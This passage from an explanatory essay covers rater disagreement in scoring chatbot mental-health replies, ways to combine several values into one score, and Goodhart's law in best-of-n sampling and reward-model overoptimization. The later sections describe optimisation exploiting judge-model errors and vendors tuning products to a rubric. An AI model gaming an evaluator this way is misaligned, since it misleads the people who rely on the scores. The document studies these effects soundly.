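An ICC also falls when the responses are all of similar quality. Suppose raters' errors have a variance of 0.5 and the real differences between responses have a variance of 0.1. Ignoring severity, the ICC is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 0.17. If the researchers add enough dangerous and excellent responses to raise the variance between responses to 1.5, the ICC rises to 0.75, although the raters' errors are unchanged. This may affect the ICCs for the two harm factors, where every psychiatrist's average was close to 4 or above.

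Those harm scores also undermine the account of C as a rater with a single coherent outlook. According to Jafari and colleagues, C saw the responses as more harmful and less adequate than the other two raters did. But on their printed rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, so C's average of 4.73 is the most favourable of the three. If C read the scale backwards, these scores reflect a mistake rather than a value judgement.

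The wording of the rubric may have caused some of the disagreement about boundaries. Level 2 is "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and level 4 is "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted". A response that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and has no disclaimer fits half of each description, so C could reasonably give it a 2 and A a 4. The reviewers of MoReBench had to split compound criteria like these, and splitting them here would have shown whether the psychiatrists agreed on the facts.

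### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so the study cannot show how consistent they were with themselves. A follow-up could test the main explanations as follows:

| Explanation | Data to collect | Result to expect if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent scoring | Second scores from the same psychiatrists some weeks later | They differ from their own earlier scores about as much as from their colleagues' |
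| Constant severity | An estimate of each rater's severity on each factor | Most of the disagreement disappears after subtracting it |
| Too little variation | Scores for clearly dangerous and clearly excellent responses | The ICC rises although the typical gap between raters stays the same |
| Ambiguous rubric | Separate yes-or-no answers for each part of a criterion | Raters agree on the parts |
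| Different values | Scores from several psychiatrists per approach, for responses with and without a reminder that the writer is an AI | The reminder raises scores mainly among those whose approach requires it |

For the last test, the psychiatrists should declare their approach before they start, which Jafari and colleagues recommend as general practice.

A rater's severity and values can overlap. C's low scores for boundaries look like a constant gap, and they may also express the view that nearly all the responses lack something essential. If so, subtracting the gap removes C's objection from a clinic's decision about whether replies are good enough to send.

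### A more specific rubric for suicide risk

Two studies at the mental health company Spring Health suggest that calibration can achieve more than Jafari and colleagues expect. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 clinicians rated how chatbots handled simulated users, some of them at risk of suicide. Pairs of clinicians gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time. The researchers attributed this to limited training and unclear response options.

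Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) then revised the rubric. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, they trained six clinicians, gave them a form with 30 defined items, and checked their agreement after every 30 conversations. Pairs of clinicians now differed on 229 of 1,350 comparisons (17%), and alpha was 0.77. Several things had changed at once, so it is unclear what caused the improvement. All six clinicians also worked for the same company. The alpha of 0.77 is not directly comparable with the psychiatrists' figures, because the clinicians used categories instead of a five-point scale and saw a wide mix of good and harmful chatbot behaviour.

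The new rubric also follows C's view rather than A's. It classes a chatbot's failure to disclose that it is an AI as suboptimal, so a clinician who agreed with A would still have to mark the chatbot down. This makes scores more consistent but does not show that A is wrong. Some stark disagreements remained. When two clinicians differed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other.

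### Combining raters who disagree

Suppose a reply to the worried patient mentions a rare cancer. Two nurses give it 1 because it will frighten the patient all night, and two give it 5 because the patient has a right to know. Its average is 3. A bland reply that gets 3 from all four nurses has the same average, although none of them strongly objects to it.

| Method | Result for 1, 1, 5 and 5 | Main weakness |
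|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 3 | Hides the split |
| Majority vote | A tie | With a fifth nurse, the losing side's view would vanish |
| Adjudication | Probably 1 or 5 | Depends on who adjudicates |
| Deliberation | Whatever the nurses agree on, if anything | Junior nurses may defer to senior ones |
| Reporting the distribution | Half 1, half 5 | Leaves the decision open |
| Modelling groups of raters | 1 for nurses who prioritise reassurance, 5 for those who prioritise candour | Needs sound groups, and a choice between them |

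The method of resolving disagreements between raters can change the result a great deal. In the disability benchmark DisaBench, the two raters disagreed on 143 of the 525 responses. Of the responses they agreed on, they labelled 17.5% harmful. A fifth rater then labelled 57 of the disputed responses harmful and 86 safe, which brought the overall rate to 23.6%, as Kim and colleagues report. Counting a response as harmful only when both raters labelled it harmful would give about 13%, and counting it when either did would give 40%.

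Deliberation can help when a rater has overlooked something, but Jafari and colleagues worry that long discussions would produce group conformity instead of independent professional judgement. A clinic could reduce this risk by collecting private scores before and after the discussion and keeping both.

### The perspectivist case

*Perspectivists* argue that datasets should preserve differing judgements as information about the raters and the cases. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from seven conferences, defends this view. It cites evidence that raters are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, and that men judging street safety miss risks that women face. If most raters are men, a majority vote can record a street as safe even when the women consistently disagree. Agreement can also be partly artificial, because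 badly paid workers may try to avoid losing money by giving the answer they think the client wants.

Some disagreement also comes from people reading the same text differently. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) asked native speakers of six languages what Reddit comments implied, and found that apparent disagreements were often different but defensible interpretations. If each comment had a single label, one of those interpretations would be counted as a mistake.

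### Grouping judgements by values

If values explain disagreement, people with similar values should agree more with one another. Researchers often use demographic groups as a substitute for groups with shared values. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters' behaviour or moral values predict safety labels better than broad demographics do, but are expensive to collect. Grouping raters by behaviour, however, may separate them by severity more than by moral outlook. For example, *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) identifies some raters who apply moral labels freely and others who apply them cautiously.

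Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group individual judgements instead of people, which allows for the same person judging one case by a duty of care and another by respect for autonomy. For a dataset of judgements about moral duties, they sorted the written reasons into three groups, one about care, one about protection and obedience to law, and one about dignity and autonomy. They then trained a model to predict each judgement from the text and its group. They scored the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a positive case above a negative one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

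| Training method | Moral duties | Chatbot safety |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Random groups | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Value or sociocultural groups | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The safety dataset has 990 conversations, each rated by 60 people, who are grouped by gender, ethnicity, age, country and education. The comparison with random groups is good evidence that the real groups carry information. But the model's input includes the group of each judgement it has to predict. In the duties dataset, that group comes from the reason given for the judgement, which may partly reveal the verdict.

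Parappan and Henao also measured how much disagreement about a conversation remained within groups of raters. Grouping raters by gender alone reduced it by 2%, while grouping them by all five characteristics reduced it by 51%. The second figure is probably inflated because the characteristics allow 120 combinations for 60 raters, so many groups are likely to contain only one person and therefore no disagreement. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the reduction comes from group size alone.

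### Graded judgements of harm

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They anchored only the ends of the scale, with a question about the weather at 0 and one about child trafficking at 100, and told raters to use their own values in between. Most prompts were deliberately borderline. People disagreed more about prompts in the middle and upper part of the range, such as a question about which objects academic studies most often report in self-harm.

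Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variance in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included interactions between traits. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, but a rater's background did little to predict how they would rate a particular prompt. Li and colleagues note that traits could explain only a limited share because most of the variation was between prompts.

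A person's earlier ratings were more useful. Given 100 of them, GPT-4.1 predicted the person's other 50 ratings with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead. Li and colleagues take this as support for modelling individual perspectives. Some of the improvement may come from severity, since a person who habitually gives high numbers is easier to predict from their own ratings than from the group's average. To test this, researchers could adjust the group's average for each person's usual gap from it and check whether predictions from personal ratings are still better.

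### A decision still needs one rule

A moderator must either delete a comment or leave it up, and the clinic can send the patient only one reply, however well researchers model the disagreement. If they predict that one group of nurses would rate a reply 1 and another would rate it 5, the clinic still has to decide whether to send it. A dataset that keeps every judgement also includes careless ones.

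Perspectivists can accept this, because a decision rule can use the whole distribution. For example, the clinic could send a reply automatically only if fewer than one nurse in ten would rate it harmful, and pass the rest to a doctor. Jafari and colleagues similarly recommend human review or more cautious behaviour where experts disagree most. The one-in-ten threshold is itself a value judgement about how much weight a minority's objection deserves, but patients and nurses can dispute it more easily than one hidden in an average.

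## Combining several values into one score

Even if the clinic's nurses agree on every score, they still have to combine the scores for honesty, kindness and safety into one number before they can say which reply is best overall. The rule for combining them contains assumptions that rater training cannot check.

### Averages that depend on the labels

Renumbering the levels of an ordinal scale can reverse the order of two averages, as it did when an excellent answer counted as 6 instead of 4. On a five-point scale, a reply rated 3 for honesty and 3 for kindness averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 for a reply rated 1 and 4. If the clinic renumbers the levels as 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, the first reply still averages 3, but the second now averages 4.5.

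If v(k) is the number attached to level k, the reply with two 3s wins only when:

v(3) − v(1) > v(4) − v(3)

In words, the step from level 1 to level 3 has to be worth more than the step from level 3 to level 4.

Measurement theorists call a statement *meaningful* if it stays true or stays false when the numbers are replaced by others that represent the same facts equally well. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) explains that any numbers that preserve the order are acceptable on an ordinal scale. Comparing two arithmetic means on such a scale is therefore meaningless in this sense, a result that appears in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (2009). Medians avoid the problem, but on a scale with few levels many replies will have the same median.

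Some comparisons of averages give the same result however the ratings are renumbered, as long as their order is kept. Ratings of 3 and 4 have a higher average than ratings of 1 and 4 whatever numbers the clinic chooses. Before relying on a difference in averages, an analyst can sort both sets of ratings from lowest to highest and compare them pair by pair. If one set is never lower and is higher in at least one pair, its average will be higher under any such numbering.

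Researchers have argued for nearly a century about whether to average ordinal ratings, according to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026). That paper recommends ordinal regression, which models the probability of each category instead of averaging the labels. The Rasch models that estimate raters' severity do this too. By contrast, in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, Moffat (2023) objects to colleagues in search-engine research who want to ban averaging scores that lack an interval scale. Moffat accepts that nobody can average two junior professors and three assistant professors, but points out that people routinely average sums of money, such as salaries.

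The example suggests asking what the numbers stand for and whether there is a reason to add them. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) similarly argues that turning "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" into 1 to 5 is one of infinitely many possible conversions, and that the choice needs to be justified. This standard seems reasonable, and under it a clinic may use 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 if it can explain why a good reply is worth so much more than an adequate one.

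### Weights as exchange rates

Even with defensible numbers for each criterion, the clinic has to decide how much of one value makes up for a lack of another. In the table below, reply A is frank and warm but barely mentions urgent symptoms. Reply B is adequate on every criterion. Reply C gives careful safety advice but is cold and evasive.

| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (out of 10) | 10 | 7 | 5 | |
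| Kindness (out of 10) | 9 | 7 | 5 | |
| Safety (out of 10) | 2 | 6 | 8 | |
| Additive rule: average of the scores | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.0 | A |
| Multiplicative rule: cube root of the product | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.8 | B |
| Threshold rule: at least 7 for safety, then the highest average | Rejected | Rejected | 6.0 | C |

Under the additive rule, values trade off against each other at a fixed rate. With equal weights, an extra point for kindness always makes up for a lost point for safety, even when the reply's safety score is already very low. If honesty has a weight of 3 and safety a weight of 2, two points of honesty count as much as three of safety.

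These rates also depend on the units. If the clinic starts marking safety out of 20 and doubles every safety score, the three totals become 23, 26 and 26, and A drops from first place to last. We therefore learn little from "equal weights" about how important each value is until we know how the clinic scored them.

Doubling the safety scores does not affect the ranking under the multiplicative rule, because it doubles every product. The exchange rate between safety and honesty varies from reply to reply under this rule. A small gain in safety is worth five times as much as an equal gain in honesty for A, because A's honesty score is five times its safety score, but only five-eighths as much for C. A score of zero on any criterion makes the whole product zero, so the clinic needs to be sure that it gives a zero only when the reply is worthless.

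Under the threshold rule, a high score on one value cannot make up for a score below the cut-off on another, so a reply that falls below it with a 6 for safety fails however honest it is. V-Dem's electoral index averages a product and a weighted sum, which makes it a compromise between the multiplicative and additive rules.

### The Human Development Index

Exchange rates can go unnoticed even in a famous index. The United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990. It combines life expectancy, education and income per head, after converting each into a component between 0 and 1. In 2010 the programme replaced the arithmetic mean of the components with the geometric mean. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, gives both formulas:

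Old HDI = (I_life + I_school + I_income) ÷ 3

New HDI = (I_life × I_school × I_income)^(1/3)

The old HDI formula treated the components as perfect substitutes, so an improvement in health counted the same whether a country's health was good or terrible. NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* defends the change by arguing that the less a country has of something, the more it benefits from an improvement.

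In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra annual income per head each country would need to keep its index constant under the new formula if life expectancy fell by one year. The answer was $0.51 in Zimbabwe, then the poorest country, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents a head and shortened the average life by a year would therefore raise its HDI. The implied value of a year of life was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times higher. The change to the geometric mean had lowered this value in all but eight of 169 countries.

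The formulas show why. The income component uses the logarithm of income, so under the old formula a year of life was worth the same percentage of income everywhere. If the endpoints of each scale stay fixed, switching to the geometric mean multiplies that value by:

I_income ÷ I_life

The value of a year of life therefore falls wherever the income component is lower than the life-expectancy component. Zimbabwe's income was close to the bottom of the scale, so the ratio was close to zero. The new formula favours whichever component a country scores lowest on, as its defenders wanted, but in the poorest countries that component was income.

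Francisco Rodriguez, who defended the index, said it was incorrect to calculate such valuations. Ravallion replied in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that Rodriguez had also criticised the old index for its constant trade-offs. Ravallion is right that this is inconsistent, because if the trade-offs were a reason to change the formula, they are also a fair test of the new one.

Fixing an index's trade-offs may worsen its rankings. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the new index also valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns, and proposed an alternative. According to *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, the alternative has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but ranks countries less sensibly. That paper traces both faults to particular axioms and shows how to build an index without them. Designers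 of an index should therefore check both its rankings and its trade-offs.

### Options that may be on a par

Some philosophers doubt that an exchange rate between two values always exists. They call two options *incommensurable* when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good, the definition used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

The main argument for incommensurability is the *small-improvement argument*. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks readers to imagine a career in law and a career in philosophy, with the details filled in so that neither seems better:

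1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 in salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. So the two original careers were not equally good, because otherwise the extra $1,000 would have put law ahead.

The clinic might face the same pattern when comparing a detailed, frank reply with a short, gentle one. Correcting a clumsy phrase improves the frank reply without making it better than the gentle one. A total score cannot represent this relation, because unequal scores would rank one reply above the other from the start, and equal scores would put the frank reply ahead once it was corrected. Giving each reply a range of scores may not help, since *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues that such ranges cannot represent the relation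 either.

Many philosophers conclude that such options cannot be compared. Chang disagrees. In Chang's example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. A series of imagined sculptors runs from Michelangelo down to the hopeless "Talentlessi", each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. A small change in one respect should not make comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and calls it being *on a par*.

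One response is that one option is better or the two are equal, but we do not know which. Chang answers with a case where ignorance is a less plausible explanation. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the original tea, but still not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what this person doesn't know. Chang's example is less persuasive for the clinic, which usually does not know how a reply will affect the patient.

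Another reply is that "better than" is vague. John Broome defends this view in a book edited by Andersson and Herlitz, using Sartre's example of a student in wartime France who must choose between looking after his mother and leaving to join the Free French Forces. Leaving is definitely better if the journey is safe enough, and staying is definitely better if it is dangerous enough. The cases in between are borderline, just as some people are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's series of sculptors depends on the same vagueness. The series resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, although removing them all does.

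Chang had anticipated this objection. She argues that tossing a coin can settle whether a borderline man counts as bald, but not whether keeping a promise is morally better than making many people happy, because in the second case there is still something to argue about. Broome has conceded that a principle he once used against incommensurability is not always true. The wider dispute is still open. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue in *The case for comparability* that the meaning of comparative words rules out incomparability, and *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) rejects some of their arguments.

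The disagreement affects how an institution may choose its weights. Chang describes different weightings as rival ways of resolving a hard case and argues that nobody may adopt one arbitrarily. If the difficulty is only vagueness, the clinic could choose any weights within the borderline range. Whichever view is right, a lead of a tenth of a point is poor evidence that one reply is better than another.

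### Criteria in the place of voters

The clinic could try to avoid exchange rates by ranking the replies on each criterion and combining the rankings. The simplest method is to compare the replies in pairs and prefer the one that ranks higher on most criteria, but this can fail to produce a winner. Suppose the rankings of three new replies, from best to worst, are D, E, F for honesty, E, F, D for kindness, and F, D, E for safety. Then D beats E on two of the three criteria, E beats F on two, and F beats D on two, so each reply loses to another.

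The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not confined to majority voting. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to scientists who judge theories by criteria such as accuracy and simplicity, with each criterion in the role of a voter. In the clinic's case, the theorem concerns any rule that turns the criteria's rankings into an overall ranking. If there are at least three replies, no such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

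- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule produces an overall ranking however the criteria rank the replies.
- **Weak Pareto:** a reply that is better on every criterion ranks higher overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two replies depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no criterion overrides all the others whenever it favours one reply.

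The clinic could drop one of the conditions. It could drop unrestricted domain if the criteria could conflict only in certain ways, but a rubric has to cope with replies that nobody has written yet. Dropping non-dictatorship allows a *lexicographic* rule, in which safety decides and the other criteria only break ties. Okasha objects to the scientific version of this rule, in which fit with the data always comes first, because data contain noise and a perfect fit is not always desirable. Raters' scores are noisy too, so a chance difference of a tenth of a point in safety could override a large difference in honesty.

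A better solution, which Okasha takes from the economist Amartya Sen, is to use more information than rankings. An interval scale for each criterion would let the clinic say that D leads E by more than E leads F on honesty, but not whether D's lead on honesty is larger than E's lead on kindness, so it is not enough. If the scales are also comparable across criteria, some rules meet all four conditions, including adding up the scores. Separate ratio scales with no negative scores also work, even without a common unit, because the clinic can multiply the scores. Doubling every safety score doubles every product, which is why it did not change the earlier ranking.

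To make interval scales comparable, the clinic still needs an exchange rate between honesty and kindness. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes grading theories on every criterion in the same qualitative terms. A rubric from "poor" to "excellent" on each criterion does something similar, but only if "good" for kindness represents as much merit as "good" for honesty. Okasha adds that richer information leaves many acceptable rules and no obvious way to choose between them. In the clinic's table, for example, the sum and the product give different winners.

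### Alternatives to a single total

An institution can also report an incomplete ranking or more than one number. The table applies four such methods to replies A, B and C. The sensitivity analysis splits the weight not given to safety equally between honesty and kindness.

| Method | Result | Cost to the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Partial ranking: one reply ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on one | No reply ranks above another | Often no decision |
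| Profile of separate scores | 10, 9, 2 for A; 7, 7, 6 for B; 5, 5, 8 for C | Readers apply their own weights, which others cannot check |
| Minimum standard for safety | Only C passes at 7; B and C pass at 6 | Small scoring errors near the cut-off decide the result |
| Sensitivity analysis over weights | A wins if safety has less than about 38% of the weight, B from there to 50%, and C above 50% | No single winner unless people agree on a range of weights |

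A less obvious problem with partial rankings is that a series of choices can leave the clinic with a worse template than it started with. Suppose it replaces a frank template with a gentle one, and later replaces the gentle one with a shortened version of the frank one. Neither new template is worse than the one it replaced, but the shortened template may be worse than the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with careers. The clinic can avoid it by comparing each new template with all the earlier ones, not only the current one.

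Changing the ranking rule from "at least as good on every criterion" to "not worse on any" lets it rank more pairs of options. But Hedden shows that if options can be on a par, this change can produce circles in which each option is better than the next.

Sensitivity analysis can also narrow a disagreement. B wins whenever safety has between 40% and 45% of the weight, so nurses who accept that range need not agree on an exact figure. They should try other formulas as well as other weights, because under the multiplicative rule B wins even with equal weights. The choice of formula hardly mattered for V-Dem's rankings, probably because countries that do well on one component of electoral democracy tend to do well on the others. The ranking of replies A, B and C depends more on the formula because the frankest and warmest reply is also the least safe.

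A minimum standard for safety is probably the best of these methods for deciding whether to send a particular reply. It would stop the reply that scored seven out of ten but didn't explain when to go to hospital. The clinic should have a second nurse check replies close to the cut-off, where scoring errors matter most. When choosing between two chatbot services, the clinic has time to look at the separate scores and try several sets of weights. If the winner keeps changing with the weights, the managers will have to argue about how much safety matters compared with honesty and kindness, and explain their answer to patients.

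## How selecting on an indicator weakens it

A clinic that scores every reply will usually send the one with the highest total. That score is likely to overstate the reply's quality even if nobody has tried to influence it, because a reply can come first partly through quality and partly through an error in its favour. How much this matters depends mostly on how often very large errors occur and which replies they affect.

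### The best of a hundred drafts

Suppose a chatbot drafts 100 replies to the worried patient, and the clinic sends the one that a judge model scores highest. AI developers call this *best-of-n sampling*. Let G be the goal, here the true quality of a draft, and let M be the indicator, its score:

M = G + error

Suppose also that quality and error are independent, and that each has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Half the variation in scores is then error, so a draft that scores m has an expected quality of m/2. For other variances the rule is:

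Expected G = m × Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(error))

The fraction is the score's reliability. If it is 0.60, the winning draft's lead over the average draft will typically shrink by 40% when another rater of the same kind scores the winning draft.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × √2, or 3.55, and its expected quality is half that.

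| Number of drafts | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality if the clinic could see G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The score overstates the winner's quality by a factor of two, and the gap widens as the clinic generates more drafts. Selection still helps, because the winner is far better than a random draft and sending any other draft would be worse on average. Each extra draft helps less, because the highest of N normal draws grows only about as fast as √(2 log N), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n sampling.

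### Four ways for the link to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call this effect *regressional* and consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. They describe three other types, which can do more damage.

The *extremal* type occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the link between indicator and goal. The indicator may be a simplification that works only for ordinary cases. For example, patients may have rated last year's replies as kinder when they contained two sympathetic sentences instead of one, so the judge model learned to reward sympathy. The highest-scoring of 10,000 drafts might contain fifteen such sentences and sound insincere. Alternatively, the relationship may change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, which varies with height in one way near the ground and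 in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. Similarly, more reassurance may improve replies until they start to leave out warning symptoms.

The *causal* type arises when somebody changes the system instead of choosing among existing cases. Suppose nurses who have more time write better replies and also ask more follow-up questions. Choosing the replies with the most questions would then tend to pick good ones. If managers order every nurse to ask five questions, the count rises but nobody has more time. That order changes the indicator directly, but changing a shared cause can also weaken the link. For instance, a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills may reduce the correlation between their scores on two tests. The pupils are not necessarily worse off, but their scores are less useful for further selection.

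In the *adversarial* type, other people or AI systems have goals of their own. A company that sells chatbots might learn what the clinic's rubric rewards and adjust its product to match. This type includes agents who divert effort towards an indicator because somebody rewards them for it. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cases *cobra effects*, after a story, possibly a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

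### Regression to the mean

An online commentary, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that the regressional type is not Goodhart's law. Tall people are on average better at basketball, and if this remains true among the very tall, height was always an imperfect measure and selecting on it has not made it worse. The commentary would apply the term "Goodhart's law" only to failures beyond the error that everyone should have expected.

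The selection model largely supports this. An extra point of score adds half a point of expected quality at every level, so the regularity does not collapse. The correlation between score and quality does fall, from 0.71 among all drafts to about 0.30 among the top 1%, but a correlation falls this way whenever someone looks only at a narrow range of scores. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already drawn a clearer connection to the fact that, when two variables are correlated, the cases most extreme on one are often not the most extreme on the other. The paper concedes that its categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

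The objection seems right about Goodhart's 1975 remark, which concerned relationships that broke down. The regressional type is still worth separating from the others because it calls for a different response. A clinic facing only this problem should keep choosing the top-scoring draft but expect it to be less good than its score suggests. If the problem is extremal, the clinic may do better with a lower-scoring draft.

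### Weak and strong versions of the law

Whether strict selection remains useful depends heavily on the *tail* of the error distribution, which describes how quickly larger errors become rarer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, assume that goal and error are independent and study the correlation between goal and indicator among the top-scoring cases. Under the *weak* law, this correlation approaches zero as selection becomes stricter, and in the clearest cases further selection is useless. Under the *strong* law, it becomes negative, so further selection does harm.

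| Goal | Error | Result of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, although the correlation slowly approaches zero |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The goal rises to a plateau (weak law) |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its average (strong law) |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | The indicator works better and better |
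| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the goal's | The correlation eventually turns negative (strong law) |

How well a high score indicates quality depends on the tail of the error distribution. A draft with a score of 10 could have a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If quality and error both have standard normal distributions, the first combination is about 72 billion times as likely, so a very high score is good evidence of high quality. If quality is still normal but large errors follow a power law, in which doubling the size of an error makes it only 16 times rarer, the second combination is about 17,000 times as likely as the first. Moderate scores still depend partly on quality, but the very highest come from rare, large errors, which are as likely to affect an average draft as a good one.

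The exponential distribution lies between these cases. When an exponential error exceeds a threshold, the expected excess is the same however high the threshold is. Raising the pass mark therefore selects drafts with larger errors but no higher quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the power-law case. If the indicator's correlation with the goal is 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% may be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are not general limits. With normal errors, picking the best of 100 works well at a correlation of only 0.71. In another of their examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, selection becomes harmful only at about the top one in four million.

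Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved a more general version for goals with a maximum and a minimum. With independent errors, the expected goal rises to its maximum, reaches a plateau or returns to its average, depending on the tail of the errors. In their simulations of best-of-n sampling with up to 512 draws, the goal clearly declined when the errors had the heaviest tails. With somewhat lighter tails, the theorem implies that the goal must eventually return to its average, but it was still rising at 512 draws, so a rising curve does not rule out a decline in larger samples.

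### Errors that depend on quality

Independence is a convenient assumption but often a poor one. A judge model that likes fluent prose may make its largest errors on replies that are fluent and wrong. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. For a jointly normal goal and error, the expected goal among cases that score above a high threshold m is approximately:

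m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With a and b equal to 1 and c equal to 0, the multiplier is one half, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result requires the goal to vary more than the error, which keeps the multiplier positive. The goal then keeps rising as selection tightens, even though its correlation with the indicator among the selected cases approaches zero. They call this "benign" and reserve "strong" for cases where selection drives the goal to its lowest possible value.

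One such case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is close to zero. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster if the error has a lighter tail, because an extreme error then requires a goal even closer to zero. This is a single artificial form of dependence between the error and the goal, so it shows that the pattern is possible but not that it is common.

Dependence can also cause trouble when the errors have no heavy tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe an indicator that is exact for very good and very bad cases but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. The noise is normal and averages zero at every level of quality. The highest scores nevertheless come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, so the goal stops improving however strict the selection. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but the correct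 value is 1, the top of the middle group, because the best cases there need the smallest errors to reach a given score.)

The outcome is worse if the indicator's errors vary most for bad cases. Gui and colleagues prove that extreme selection then leads to the quality level with the widest spread of errors, which may be worse than choosing at random. This can happen even when the indicator is accurate on average. In one simulated failure, it still ranked pairs of cases correctly 83% of the time.

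*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when this kind of decline begins. Suppose safe drafts score higher than unsafe ones on average, but the scores of unsafe drafts are more spread out. With normal scores, the best unsafe draft catches up with the best safe one at roughly:

n = exp((difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

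With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the formula gives about seven drafts if the means differ by 1 and about 3,000 if they differ by 2. It shows the rough scale of the problem, not the best number of drafts, and it is less accurate for small numbers.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a toy recommender system to illustrate how much quality can be lost by selecting on an indicator. Their indicator had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but it underestimated how easily recommendations change a user's tastes. Among 100,000 settings, the one with the highest indicator score had a goal score of 986, whereas the best available setting had 56,539.

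### Over-optimised reward models

These questions matter in practice to AI developers, who often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the first systematic measurements of what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a reward model. To avoid the cost of human labels, the researchers treated one large reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold one.

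They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. But d grows slowly with n, from about 1.9 at n = 100 to 3.2 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000, which is good evidence that they had not just fitted noise.

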